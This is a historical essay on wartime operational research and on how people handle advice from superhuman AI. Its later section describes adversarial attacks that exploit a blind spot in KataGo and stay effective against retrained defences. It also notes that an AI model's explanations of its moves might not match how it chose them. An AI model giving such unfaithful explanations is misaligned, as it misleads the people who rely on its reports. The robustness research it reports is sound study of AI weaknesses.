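The main operation began on 13 April 1943 with 131 aircraft, about half the 260 that the planners thought necessary. By the end of the month, 81 U-boats had crossed the patrolled strip. Crews sighted U-boats 36 times, attacked 22 times (about once for every four crossings), and sank one.

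Dönitz then changed his tactics because aircraft with searchlights were surprising his boats at night. The boats carried a receiver that warned them of the older British radar but could not detect the new one. On 27 April he ordered crews to stay submerged at night, surface by day to charge their batteries, and fight if an aircraft caught them on the surface.

The table uses McCue's figures. The fifth column applies the density method to all U-boats in the Bay, because nobody knew exactly how many were on the surface. Its values therefore fall when boats spend more time submerged, even if the aircrews search just as well.

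| 1943 | Hours flown | Average U-boats in the Bay | Sightings | Square miles searched per hour | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4,600 | 11.5 | 42 | 104 | 1 |
| April | 4,200 | 10.3 | 52 | 156 | 1 |
| May | 5,350 | 11.4 | 98 | 210 | 7 |
| June | 5,900 | 7.3 | 60 | 181 | 4 |
| July | 8,700 | 10.3 | 81 | 118 | 13 |
| August | 7,000 | 5.5 | 7 | 24 | 5 |
| September | 8,000 | 9.1 | 21 | 38 | 2 |
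| October | 6,000 | 10.3 | 12 | 25 | 0 |

Between May and the first week of August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22, according to the Air Ministry, whose totals include attacks by aircraft from Gibraltar and French North Africa. On 5 August the boats went back to crossing submerged by day. From then through the end of October, about 162 crossed and only three were lost.

At first sight, the summer's results support the forecast. From May to July, the Bay patrols sank 24 boats in 261 crossings, or 9 per cent. Over a voyage out and back, that comes to about 18 per cent, a little below the 20 to 25 per cent the section had predicted. Coastal Command achieved this without the extra bombers.

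But the planners had expected to catch most boats at night with the new radar, and night patrols never became as efficient as the section had hoped. Dönitz's order made up the difference. Sightings per crossing rose from 0.44 in the second half of April to 0.92 from May to July, partly because of extra flying. Boats that stayed on the surface to fight were also much easier to hit, and the share of daytime sightings that ended in a sinking rose from 9 per cent to about 20. If Dönitz had told his crews to surface by day but dive as soon as they saw an aircraft, the forecast would probably have looked much too optimistic.

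Slessor was therefore right that nobody could calculate the result in advance, though the main surprise was a bad German decision rather than the human qualities he had listed. Courage did matter, because the method assumed that pilots would keep coming in low, and Walton reports that U-boat gunners shot down about 11 per cent of the aircraft that attacked them in July and August. The section calculated that the exchange of losses still strongly favoured the Allies, so Coastal Command did not switch to bombing from a safer height.

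From mid-June the boats often crossed in groups of three to combine their fire. The section reached what the Air Ministry calls the "odd conclusion" that three boats together were no more dangerous to attack than one. It had little evidence, since U-boats probably shot down no more than 25 aircraft in the three months. Sinclair's fear of German fighters proved exaggerated. Over the whole Bay campaign the enemy shot down about 53 aircraft in some 9,000 daytime sorties, or 0.6 per cent, a small fraction of Bomber Command's usual loss rate over Germany.

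Whether the Bay patrols were decisive is less clear. They sank only nine boats from March to the end of May 1943, when Dönitz withdrew from the convoy routes, so they can't have been the main reason he withdrew. John Terraine, speaking at the symposium published as the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Seek and Sink* (1992), argued that the best way to sink U-boats was to defend convoys, because the boats had to come to their targets. Most of the 42 boats lost that May went down outside the Bay, which fits his argument.

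The later sinkings in the Bay still hurt the Germans. On 30 July aircraft and warships destroyed a group of three U-boats, two of which were carrying supplies for other boats. A supply boat could keep about ten U-boats at sea for an extra month, so losing one did more damage than losing an ordinary boat.

The patrols also slowed the boats they failed to sink. A crossing with as little time as possible on the surface took 125 hours, compared with 71 for one that allowed one more hour of surfacing. Over the trip out and back, the slower crossing left each boat four and a half fewer days to attack ships.

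McCue tried to measure this with a model of the whole Atlantic campaign from January 1942 to January 1944. In the model, without the Bay patrols, the U-boats would have sunk only 26 more merchant ships if they had still crossed mostly submerged, but 145 more if they had crossed on the surface.

The first number is surprisingly small. By the wartime rule of eight merchant ships saved for each U-boat sunk, sinking 44 boats in the Bay over those two years should have saved about 350 ships. In the model, however, the French ports could not repair boats as fast as they came in, so many of the sunk boats would only have joined the queue for repairs. If that is right, the planners overestimated the value of sinking a U-boat in the Bay and underestimated the value of frightening its crew. The patrols were probably still worth the effort. McCue estimates that the command spent about 78,000 man-hours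 on flying and maintenance for each boat it sank, while the Germans needed at least 250,000 to build one.

### Cherwell's case for bombing houses

A year before the Bay dispute, scientists had argued over the bombing itself. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant, studied photographs taken by night bombers. He found that only one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers that inaccurate could hit few targets smaller than a city. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to focus its attacks on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

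Lord Cherwell, a physicist and Churchill's personal adviser, estimated what such bombing could do in a memo to Churchill on 30 March, since known as the dehousing paper. He started from the German raids on British towns, where a ton of bombs had made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected a British bomber to fly about 14 sorties in its life and carry three tons on each, for a total of about 40 tons. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on the 58 largest German towns, he calculated, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes. Cherwell thought there was little doubt that this would "break the spirit of the people".

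Sir Henry Tizard, whose committee had promoted radar before the war, made the same calculation with less optimistic figures. The last row of the table applies Cherwell's ratio to both totals.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers built by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of bombs falling on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons on built-up areas by mid-1943 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 5–10 million |

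Tizard's first two figures would give 70,000 tons if every bomber dropped its full 40 tons by June 1943. But an aircraft delivered that May could not fly all its 14 sorties in time. Blackett, who checked the paper separately, thought Cherwell's main mistake was overlooking this.

Cherwell also did not account for bombs falling on streets already in ruins. If bombs fell at random and each ton could make 100 people homeless in an undamaged town, 200,000 tons would leave about 60 per cent of the 22 million homeless, rather than 91 per cent. This error is much smaller than the one in the tonnage.

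According to *Science and Government* (1961), by the novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, Tizard thought Cherwell's estimate was five times too high and Blackett thought it was six times too high. Cherwell replied to Tizard that he had only meant to show that bombing could do great damage. The government kept to its policy. Blackett later recalled an Air Ministry joke that anyone who added two and two and made four must have been talking to Tizard and Blackett.

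Tizard did not oppose bombing in principle. He concluded that attacks on housing could not be decisive by mid-1943 with the aircraft Britain would have, but might be on a much larger scale. He and Cherwell therefore disagreed mostly about quantities, which were easier to check than the claim that homeless people would stop supporting the war.

The evidence for that claim was poor even then. Cherwell cited signs of strain in Hull after German raids. But about a week after his minute, Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, the scientists who led a survey of Hull and Birmingham, reported finding no panic or breakdown of morale in either city.

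Snow wrote that postwar surveys showed Cherwell's estimate of the destruction was ten times too high, so even his critics had overestimated it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1945 that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless and had destroyed or badly damaged about a fifth of the country's housing. So after three years, and with American help, the bombers had done about a third of what Cherwell expected from Britain alone in 15 months. The survey also found that German morale had fallen, but people had gone on working as long as they had the means to.

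Snow presented the quarrel as the moment when Britain chose the wrong strategy because of a bad calculation. The dates make that doubtful, because the order to attack civilian morale came six weeks before Cherwell's minute, and Harris had taken over Bomber Command in between. Many historians therefore think that the minute justified the policy rather than caused it. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, in their official history of the bombing offensive (1961), still considered it important, because Churchill's closest scientific adviser had supported the offensive when its critics wanted to use the bombers elsewhere.

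## What decided whether officers accepted the advice

Cherwell's calculation supported a policy the government had already chosen, and Tizard and Blackett failed to change that policy when they argued against it. But scientists could also change commanders' minds. Blackett persuaded the Admiralty to sail larger convoys than it had thought safe.

The table compares ten pieces of advice. It leaves out Wald's work, because nobody has found a decision that followed from it.

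| Advice | Belief it contradicted | Cost of trying it | Time until results showed | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explode depth charges near the surface | The U-boat will already be deep | Low, but it needed a new pistol | Over a year, mostly waiting for the pistol | An Admiralty committee | Accepted, 1941 |
| Improve aim instead of building a bigger bomb | Crews aim well, so the charge must be too weak | Very low | Months | Coastal Command | The bomb went ahead, but crews later corrected their aim |
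| Sail larger convoys | Large convoys are more dangerous | No new equipment, but one disaster could cost many ships | Months | The Admiralty | Accepted, 1943 |
| Fly bombers in a dense stream | Bombers will collide | Low | Weeks or months | Bomber Command | Accepted in stages |
| Stop weaving over the target | Weaving spoils the gunners' aim | Low | Months | Harris | Accepted, 1943 |
| Split the stream into several forces | The existing tactics still work | Low | Months | Harris | Accepted, 1944, after heavy losses |
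| Remove two gun turrets | Gunners protect the bomber | High for the whole force, moderate for a few squadrons | Months | Possibly nobody above Dickins | Never tried |
| Recognise that experience no longer saves crews | Crews become safer after a few operations | No equipment, but a risk to morale | None, since the evidence was past losses | Bomber Command | Rejected |
| Send many more heavy bombers to the Bay of Biscay | They do more good over Germany | Fewer raids on Germany | Months | Churchill and his ministers | Refused |
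| Expect much less from bombing houses | Homeless Germans will lose the will to fight | Giving up the main offensive, or part of it | A year or more | The government | Rejected |

Ten cases are too few to measure how much each possible cause mattered, but one counterexample can show that a cause did not guarantee acceptance, or that officers sometimes accepted advice without it.

### The adviser's standing and access

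Dyson thought the Navy listened to its scientists better than Bomber Command did because of who led the scientists. Blackett was a famous physicist with a secure academic career, so he could threaten to resign if the admirals ignored him, and they respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins was a civil servant with neither advantage, so in Dyson's view he gave Harris "information rather than advice". Dyson also told Web of Stories that his section had no contact with Blackett. He thought this was deliberate, because the scientists at the Admiralty and Coastal Command were highly critical of what Bomber Command was doing.

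But Blackett was just as famous when he argued against bombing cities, and his fame didn't help him. His naval past may even have counted against him at the Air Ministry. Dickins was running the section when Harris tightened the bomber stream, told crews to stop weaving and later split the stream up. Blackett's advantages were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an adviser to succeed.

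An adviser's standing may have had more effect on which ideas reached the commander than on whether he accepted them. Dickins had access to Harris but may have kept quiet about the turrets. A man freer to resign might have spoken up.

Being close to the staff helped. In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved out of the headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. The Air Ministry found that the section's work soon fell below standard away from the operations and intelligence branches, and it later moved back into a headquarters. Coastal Command chose the 600-pound bomb without involving its scientists, which also suggests that closeness mattered.

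Scientists who stayed at a command also outlasted its officers. Operations staff rarely served there for more than a year, while Dickins advised Harris throughout Harris's time there. His section would therefore often have known better than the staff what the command had already tried. But the turret proposal also came from inside the headquarters, and the command still didn't adopt it.

### Short reasons and cheap trials

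Officers could follow the reasoning behind nearly all the advice they accepted. The shallow depth setting and the bomber stream could each be explained in a sentence or two. Larnder made it the scientists' job to be convincing. In his 1943 instructions to the Coastal Command section, he wrote that a report meant to provoke action should estimate what the command would gain. He considered the section to have failed if the air staff would not support a report's findings in the covering letter, because it had not convinced its own command on an important point.

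A short reason was not enough, though. The case for removing the turrets and the finding about experience were easy to understand, but officers accepted neither. Williams's forecast for the Bay began with a simple multiplication, but it did not persuade Portal.

It is harder to tell whether officers needed a short reason, because the analysts nearly always gave them one. The closest thing to an exception is the advice to space depth charges 100 feet apart, which depended on a fairly long calculation. Coastal Command accepted it quickly, but its officers could look at photographs of where the charges had fallen. None of these cases shows what a commander would have done with good advice that nobody could explain to him.

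Most of the accepted advice also took few resources to try and was easy to abandon. Crews could have gone back to a deeper setting, and the Navy could have made its next convoys smaller. But improving the crews' aim would have taken few resources too, and Coastal Command still developed a bigger bomb. Bomber Command could have split its stream on any night, yet it waited until several raids had gone badly.

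An American case suggests that officers would sometimes take an irreversible risk on analysts' advice. In 1943 the US Navy sent escort carriers to attack the U-boats that refuelled others at sea, although the attacks might have shown the Germans that the Allies were reading their Enigma messages. According to HistoryNet, a small team of civilian analysts persuaded senior officers that the targets were worth the risk. The article is full of praise for the analysts and may exaggerate their part. If this account is right, though, the Navy risked its best source of intelligence on their advice, and could not have undone the damage if the Germans had realised their messages were being read.

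Trials that needed few resources rarely settled an argument quickly, because so much else affected losses and sinkings. Even the Cologne raid was only a weak test of the collision forecast. The small commitment probably mattered mainly because a commander who accepted the scientists' advice had less to lose if they were wrong.

### What commanders wanted and what had gone wrong

The advice that commanders accepted offered them more of what they already wanted, such as more U-boats sunk or fewer bombers lost, and left them in charge of the same forces. Sending heavy bombers to the Bay would have taken them away from the offensive against Germany. McCue writes that this decision was so bound up with rivalries between services and allies, and with moral questions, that Blackett's analyses "could gain no traction".

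Kirby and Capey (1997), in *The area bombing of Germany in World War II*, give the scientists more credit, arguing that civilian researchers' views were decisive both times Bomber Command had to turn from cities to precise targets, for the U-boat war and for the Normandy landings. Their case is stronger for Normandy than for the Bay of Biscay, where McCue seems closer to the truth because Churchill would not move Harris's bombers to the patrols.

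Before the invasion, Zuckerman advised the Allied air force set up to support it. The British plan was to have heavy bombers attack the railways the Germans would need to bring up troops. Harris wanted to limit his command's part in the invasion. In a memo of 31 December 1943, which Wakelam quotes, he told his deputy to prepare a paper emphasising that heavy bombers were usually ineffective against small targets and that railways were poor targets.

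Six weeks later Harris had figures from his own scientists. They calculated that a 50-acre rail yard would need 110 sorties using Oboe, an accurate radio bombing aid, or well over 1,000 using H2S, a radar carried in the bomber.

American economists wanted to bomb oil plants instead. As Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, the two best-informed bodies drew opposite conclusions from the same data on the German economy. General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, could not simply defer to the experts. He chose the railways in March 1944 because he needed speed most, and that plan seemed to promise faster results. Harris had to carry out a plan he had opposed because it suited his commander.

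The bombing results suggest that Harris's scientists did not simply supply the figures he wanted, even though he had stated his conclusion before the figures arrived. In June the section reported that the command had sent 1.72 times the originally estimated weight of bombs against 11 rail yards, and that four of the yards still needed more attacks. The original estimate was probably the section's own. If so, its scientists had understated the difficulty that Harris wanted to stress.

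A commander could also reject advice meant to serve his own aims. Harris wanted to lose fewer bombers, and Smeed and Dyson said removing the turrets would achieve this. Both the turret proposal and the finding about experience contradicted what the command told its own crews. Harris was willing to tell crews they were wrong about collisions and weaving, but his headquarters may have found it harder to withdraw its own reassurances. The evidence for this is thin, since both cases come mainly from Dyson.

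A crisis could make a command more willing to listen. Many senior officers rejected Butt's report on how few bombers reached their targets, but Portal did not. According to Gordon, the report first circulated on 18 August 1941, Portal recommended a scientific section to Churchill on 11 September, and seven scientists were at work by the end of that month. In July 1942, after 12 attacks on Essen, the group captain in charge of operations wrote that "we have proved conclusively the inefficacy of our present methods".

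The timing of a crisis may also explain why nobody acted on Appleyard's analysis of convoy defence in 1918. Waters describes how shipping losses had been falling since the middle of 1917, when the Admiralty began to introduce ocean convoys. By the time the analysis appeared, the convoys were working, and the Admiralty had little reason to look for a better convoy size. Blackett, by contrast, made his case while U-boats were sinking a great many ships.

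But a crisis did not determine which remedy officers chose. Joubert wanted a bigger bomb because the depth charge had disappointed him, and Bomber Command's heavy losses in early 1944 persuaded Harris to split the stream but not to remove the turrets.

### Whether scientists overruled the officers

After Coastal Command changed the depth setting, its results improved much more slowly than HistoryNet's account suggests. HistoryNet writes that apparently tiny changes doubled or tripled the effectiveness of the anti-submarine campaign "in a single leap", and that the analysts earned the trust of "the brass" through "almost oracular feats". Popular histories often describe clever civilians winning over officers who are set in their ways.

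In OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), the historian William Thomas explains how this kind of story grew. He says people described the wartime work vaguely as applying "scientific method", which let them fold it into a larger story about science winning the war, alongside radar and the atomic bomb. In 1945 Bernal even supposed that it marked the start of an epoch in which people could plan human progress intelligently. According to Thomas, most of the actual work was gathering evidence to see whether a practice needed rethinking.

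In *Rational Action* (2015), which he summarises in CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*, Thomas says that analysts built on what officers already knew. They spelled out the reasons behind a practice, checked whether those reasons were consistent, and collected data to see what course of action made sense. Officers might not follow every step of the analysis, but they could generally judge whether it was helping them. Thomas's earlier paper, *The heuristics of war* (2007), also argued that the scientists studied military methods and did not try to replace them.

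Blackett agreed. In a 1953 lecture he denied that operational research meant "the bright scientist suddenly intervening and telling the experts [the officers] what to do".

Many of the cases fit this account. Coastal Command's staff knew that surfaced U-boats mattered before Williams wrote his report, and Harris doubted the value of weaving before he asked for a study of it. When Bomber Command's section recommended more training in map reading at night in February 1942, the staff officer for navigation wanted to send a shortened version of the report to every training school. The Air Ministry's caution about crediting changes to the scientists alone is also consistent with this account.

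The argument over convoys also fits fairly well. Blackett checked whether the officers' reasons were consistent and showed that the Navy's own rule for assigning escorts contradicted its belief in small convoys. But the admirals had not drawn that conclusion themselves, and he needed weeks to persuade them. Of the cases in the table, this is the one the popular story describes most accurately.

Some officers did resent the scientists. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett, who commanded the crews that marked targets for other bombers, complained that scientists tended to start with preconceived ideas and then try to prove them, right or wrong. Harris may have been protecting his pride when he replied to a proposal for new tactics by saying that he and his staff already had most of it in mind. Thomas's account explains most of the advice that officers accepted, but explains less about why they rejected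 the rest.

Historians also disagree about Harris. Kirby and Capey question how independent his scientists could be, given his fixed views on bombing policy. In *Bomber Command Strategy* (2017), Terry Copp sides with Wakelam and writes that Harris relied on the section throughout the war. Copp cites, among other things, its monthly report on losses and interceptions. He supervised Wakelam's doctoral thesis, so their views are not entirely independent. The monthly report is also an example of what Dyson called information, and Harris could have relied on it heavily without ever hearing advice he disliked.

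### The failures that nobody wrote up

Much of the evidence comes from the scientists themselves. *The Origins of OR*, a bibliography from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, lists five published works on Coastal Command's section, three of them by former members. It lists four on Bomber Command's section, two of them by Dyson. Charles McArthur, a wartime bombardier who became a mathematician, wrote a history of the American analysts in the Eighth Air Force. His aim, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force*, was "to document the important role played by civilian analysts".

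Commanders' praise is not neutral evidence either. Harris wrote that fighting a modern war without an operational research section "would be unthinkable", but he and the other senior officers whom the Air Ministry quotes were also arguing that the RAF should keep its sections in peacetime.

Larnder's rules for reports would have hidden some failures from outsiders. He gave the example of a study that found the best way to use some equipment, but also found that Coastal Command had consistently used it badly. He wrote that other commands should hear about the best method, but that the section should rewrite the report so nobody could deduce the misuse. This was sensible if he wanted officers to keep speaking freely to the scientists, but it also meant that the most widely circulated reports were the most flattering. The section gave other advice by word of mouth or in short notes on files,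 so the record of a rejected idea could easily be lost.

The Navy's records also have gaps. Waters, who helped write the Admiralty's staff history of the U-boat war, learned that the plots from the U-boat tracking room were burned at Liverpool on the night Germany's defeat was celebrated. Commanders-in-chief did not have to keep war diaries, and the Admiralty forbade any criticism, even implied, of the people and policies involved.

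Suppose analysts gave 60 pieces of good advice and 40 pieces of bad advice, and historians later mentioned 90 per cent of the good advice but only 20 per cent of the bad. A reader would find 54 good examples and 8 bad ones, and might conclude that the analysts were right 87 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent.

Some mistakes did reach the histories. Gordon says Bomber Command's section first focused on getting the bombers to arrive and bomb close together. Under a method called Shaker, the leading aircraft lit up the target with flares, the next ones dropped incendiaries, and the rest bombed the fires. The bombing immediately became more concentrated, but the leaders often picked the wrong place, so the whole force missed together. The section discovered the problem through further analysis, which is probably one reason the story survives.

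Waters gives a more serious example, in which a scientist overruled officers who were right. Early in the war, a U-boat sank a ship bound for Gibraltar after its convoy's escorts had left partway, as ordered. The Naval Staff counted the ship as a convoy loss. Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Navy, objected that a ship without an escort was not in convoy, and had the figures changed to show what escorts achieved.

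Some months later, according to Waters, Cherwell made the Naval Staff go back to the old method despite its vigorous opposition. If 1,000 ships sailed in convoy, and U-boats sank 10 under escort and another 10 after the escorts had left, the old method would double the apparent loss rate of convoys from 1 per cent to 2 and make sailing alone look safer than it was.

Waters believed that the Navy therefore let too many ships sail alone for the rest of the war. He detested Cherwell, whom he called an "evil genius". He did not estimate how many ships were lost because of the change, and he did not know whether the file recording the decision had survived.

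## How people have handled advice from machines that outperform them

Wartime officers could follow the reasoning behind nearly all the advice they accepted, so their choices tell us little about how people treat advice that nobody can explain. Chess and Go players have more experience with such advice, because programs have played both games better than any human for years and professionals train with them. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 2026, when AI began to produce proofs faster than people could read them. Armed forces now use AI in their headquarters too, but mostly to speed up work their staffs could already do.

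### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It picks a move by combining a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The network outputs numbers and the search produces lists of moves, so neither provides a reason that a player could use directly.

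Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lacked. They assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the space of numbers the network computes for a position, and looked for the simplest directions that fitted AlphaZero's plans. They kept only ideas that a second AI could learn from examples and that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

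They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each player first attempted a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's moves and the main lines it had calculated, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers below are worked out from the published percentages.

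| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the position around Black's king so much that in one line White could sacrifice the queen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the lesson, and solved two of four afterwards.

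Players did not pick up another idea, which was to gain space on the board instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in the first round missed it in the last. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more.

The overall improvement is a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, and the grandmasters may have learned something cruder, such as distrusting the most natural move. The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage people could learn, because Schut and colleagues selected ideas that were easy to teach to another AI. Some of that advantage is sheer calculating power, which can't be taught.

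Explanations may since have become easier to get. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now justify their moves in English. These explanations would help a player a great deal if they matched how the model chose the move, but a model could also give a plausible explanation that didn't match.

### How professional Go changed after 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals soon began training with programs of similar strength. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how their play changed. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare 5.8 million opening moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 with the best move available in each position.

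The quality of play had improved little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also broke from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. After 2016, the gap was about 0.09, even though the other moves had also improved.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves. To test that, Shin and colleagues looked only at the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that these had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, and by that stage nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players therefore seem to have learned something more general. The test is imperfect because a move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be one that a player learned from a program.

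More recent work suggests that the change began earlier. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on each other. When this dependence is strong, a single move can affect several fights at once. This complexity started to rise around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before.

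General improvement in skill can't easily explain the rise, because stronger amateurs play less tangled games. The rise brought professionals closer to the programs, but people still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while programs seem much less affected.

The effect on openings looks smaller over a longer period. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that superhuman programs disrupted openings only modestly and briefly when compared with four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining. Nevertheless, 60 per cent of chess players surveyed in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style.

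Professional Go players also now train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026). This is a reasonable way to learn Go because a player can try a move in hundreds of practice games, use the program to see what happens if the opponent replies differently, and lose at most a game if the move turns out badly.

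### Strange play that beats superhuman programs

Copying a program is riskier when it has a weakness that its normal results do not reveal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which won more than 97 per cent of its games against it. The program won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn its method and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

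In the main version of the attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board. A novice can easily learn to defend against this. But hardly any normal opponent would play this way, so KataGo could have an excellent record against strong players and still have the flaw.

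KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The new version defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether this defence and a stronger one of their own could withstand new attackers. For their defence, they trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker.

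The third column below shows how much KataGo searched before each move. It is already superhuman at 64 on this scale.

| Version of KataGo | New or old attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
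| May 2024, with more such training | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences did help. So did more search. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the December 2023 version lost 65 per cent of games to the new ring attack at a search level of 4,096, but only 27 per cent at 65,536. Even so, attacking took much less computing power than defending. The separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5 per cent of what had gone into the program it beat.

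Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. A human who understands the trick can handle all of them about equally well. KataGo apparently learned to handle the particular shapes in its training games without learning the general rule. The "gift" attack exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

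Separate teams had built other programs with the same flaw. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five that lose to ring attacks. The researchers suspected the type of neural network these programs shared, so they trained a program with a different type, but it lost to the same attack. They now think the more likely cause is that the programs learned by playing copies of themselves, which would never have tried such an attack. If so, asking a second program to check the first one's moves would give little protection, because both would probably miss the same danger.

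Nobody appears to have published a complete defence since then. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still described KataGo as a state-of-the-art program that researchers had found ways to exploit.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a much better way to handle advice they can't understand, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. The checker relies on a small core program that people can inspect. A mathematician can then accept a proof of several thousand pages without reading it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

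Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless author could prove a theorem slightly different from the one they intended. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, and an expert can read it.

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose offers no such guarantee. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 unsolved problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. That is 0.4 per cent, but the share may rise, because one day is too short to find every mistake in so many papers. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code for a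 proof checker.

A proof checker catches mistakes like a sign error in the middle of an argument. Someone reading the other 55 per cent has to follow the reasoning, or wait for someone who can, however good the model's results have been so far.

### What armed forces use AI for

The best-known military system is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Its use has spread quickly, to more than 100,000 American personnel (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

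Its main benefit so far is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American command reportedly used it to get information to senior officers in minutes instead of hours or days, and quickly struck thousands of targets.

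AI also helps with supply. During the same war, technical specialists worked alongside US Transportation Command staff and prototyped dozens of applications, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The arrangement resembles that of the Second World War's scientific sections, which also worked inside headquarters.

Other armed forces have their own systems. Ukraine uses several to combine battlefield reports and recommend actions, and Israel has used two, Gospel and Lavender, to suggest targets in Gaza. Some systems can also propose courses of action to a commander, but Kahn and colleagues write that most military decision aids are still in development. In these cases, there is no public evidence that a commander has yet had to decide whether to accept a whole plan from a system that outperforms his staff.

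### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

People can rely too much on a machine or too little. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because the system misidentified friendly aircraft and crews were used to leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

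Researchers call relying too much on a machine's advice automation bias, and relying too little on it algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, on how both errors vary with people's knowledge of AI. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

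People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while those who know more also know its limits.

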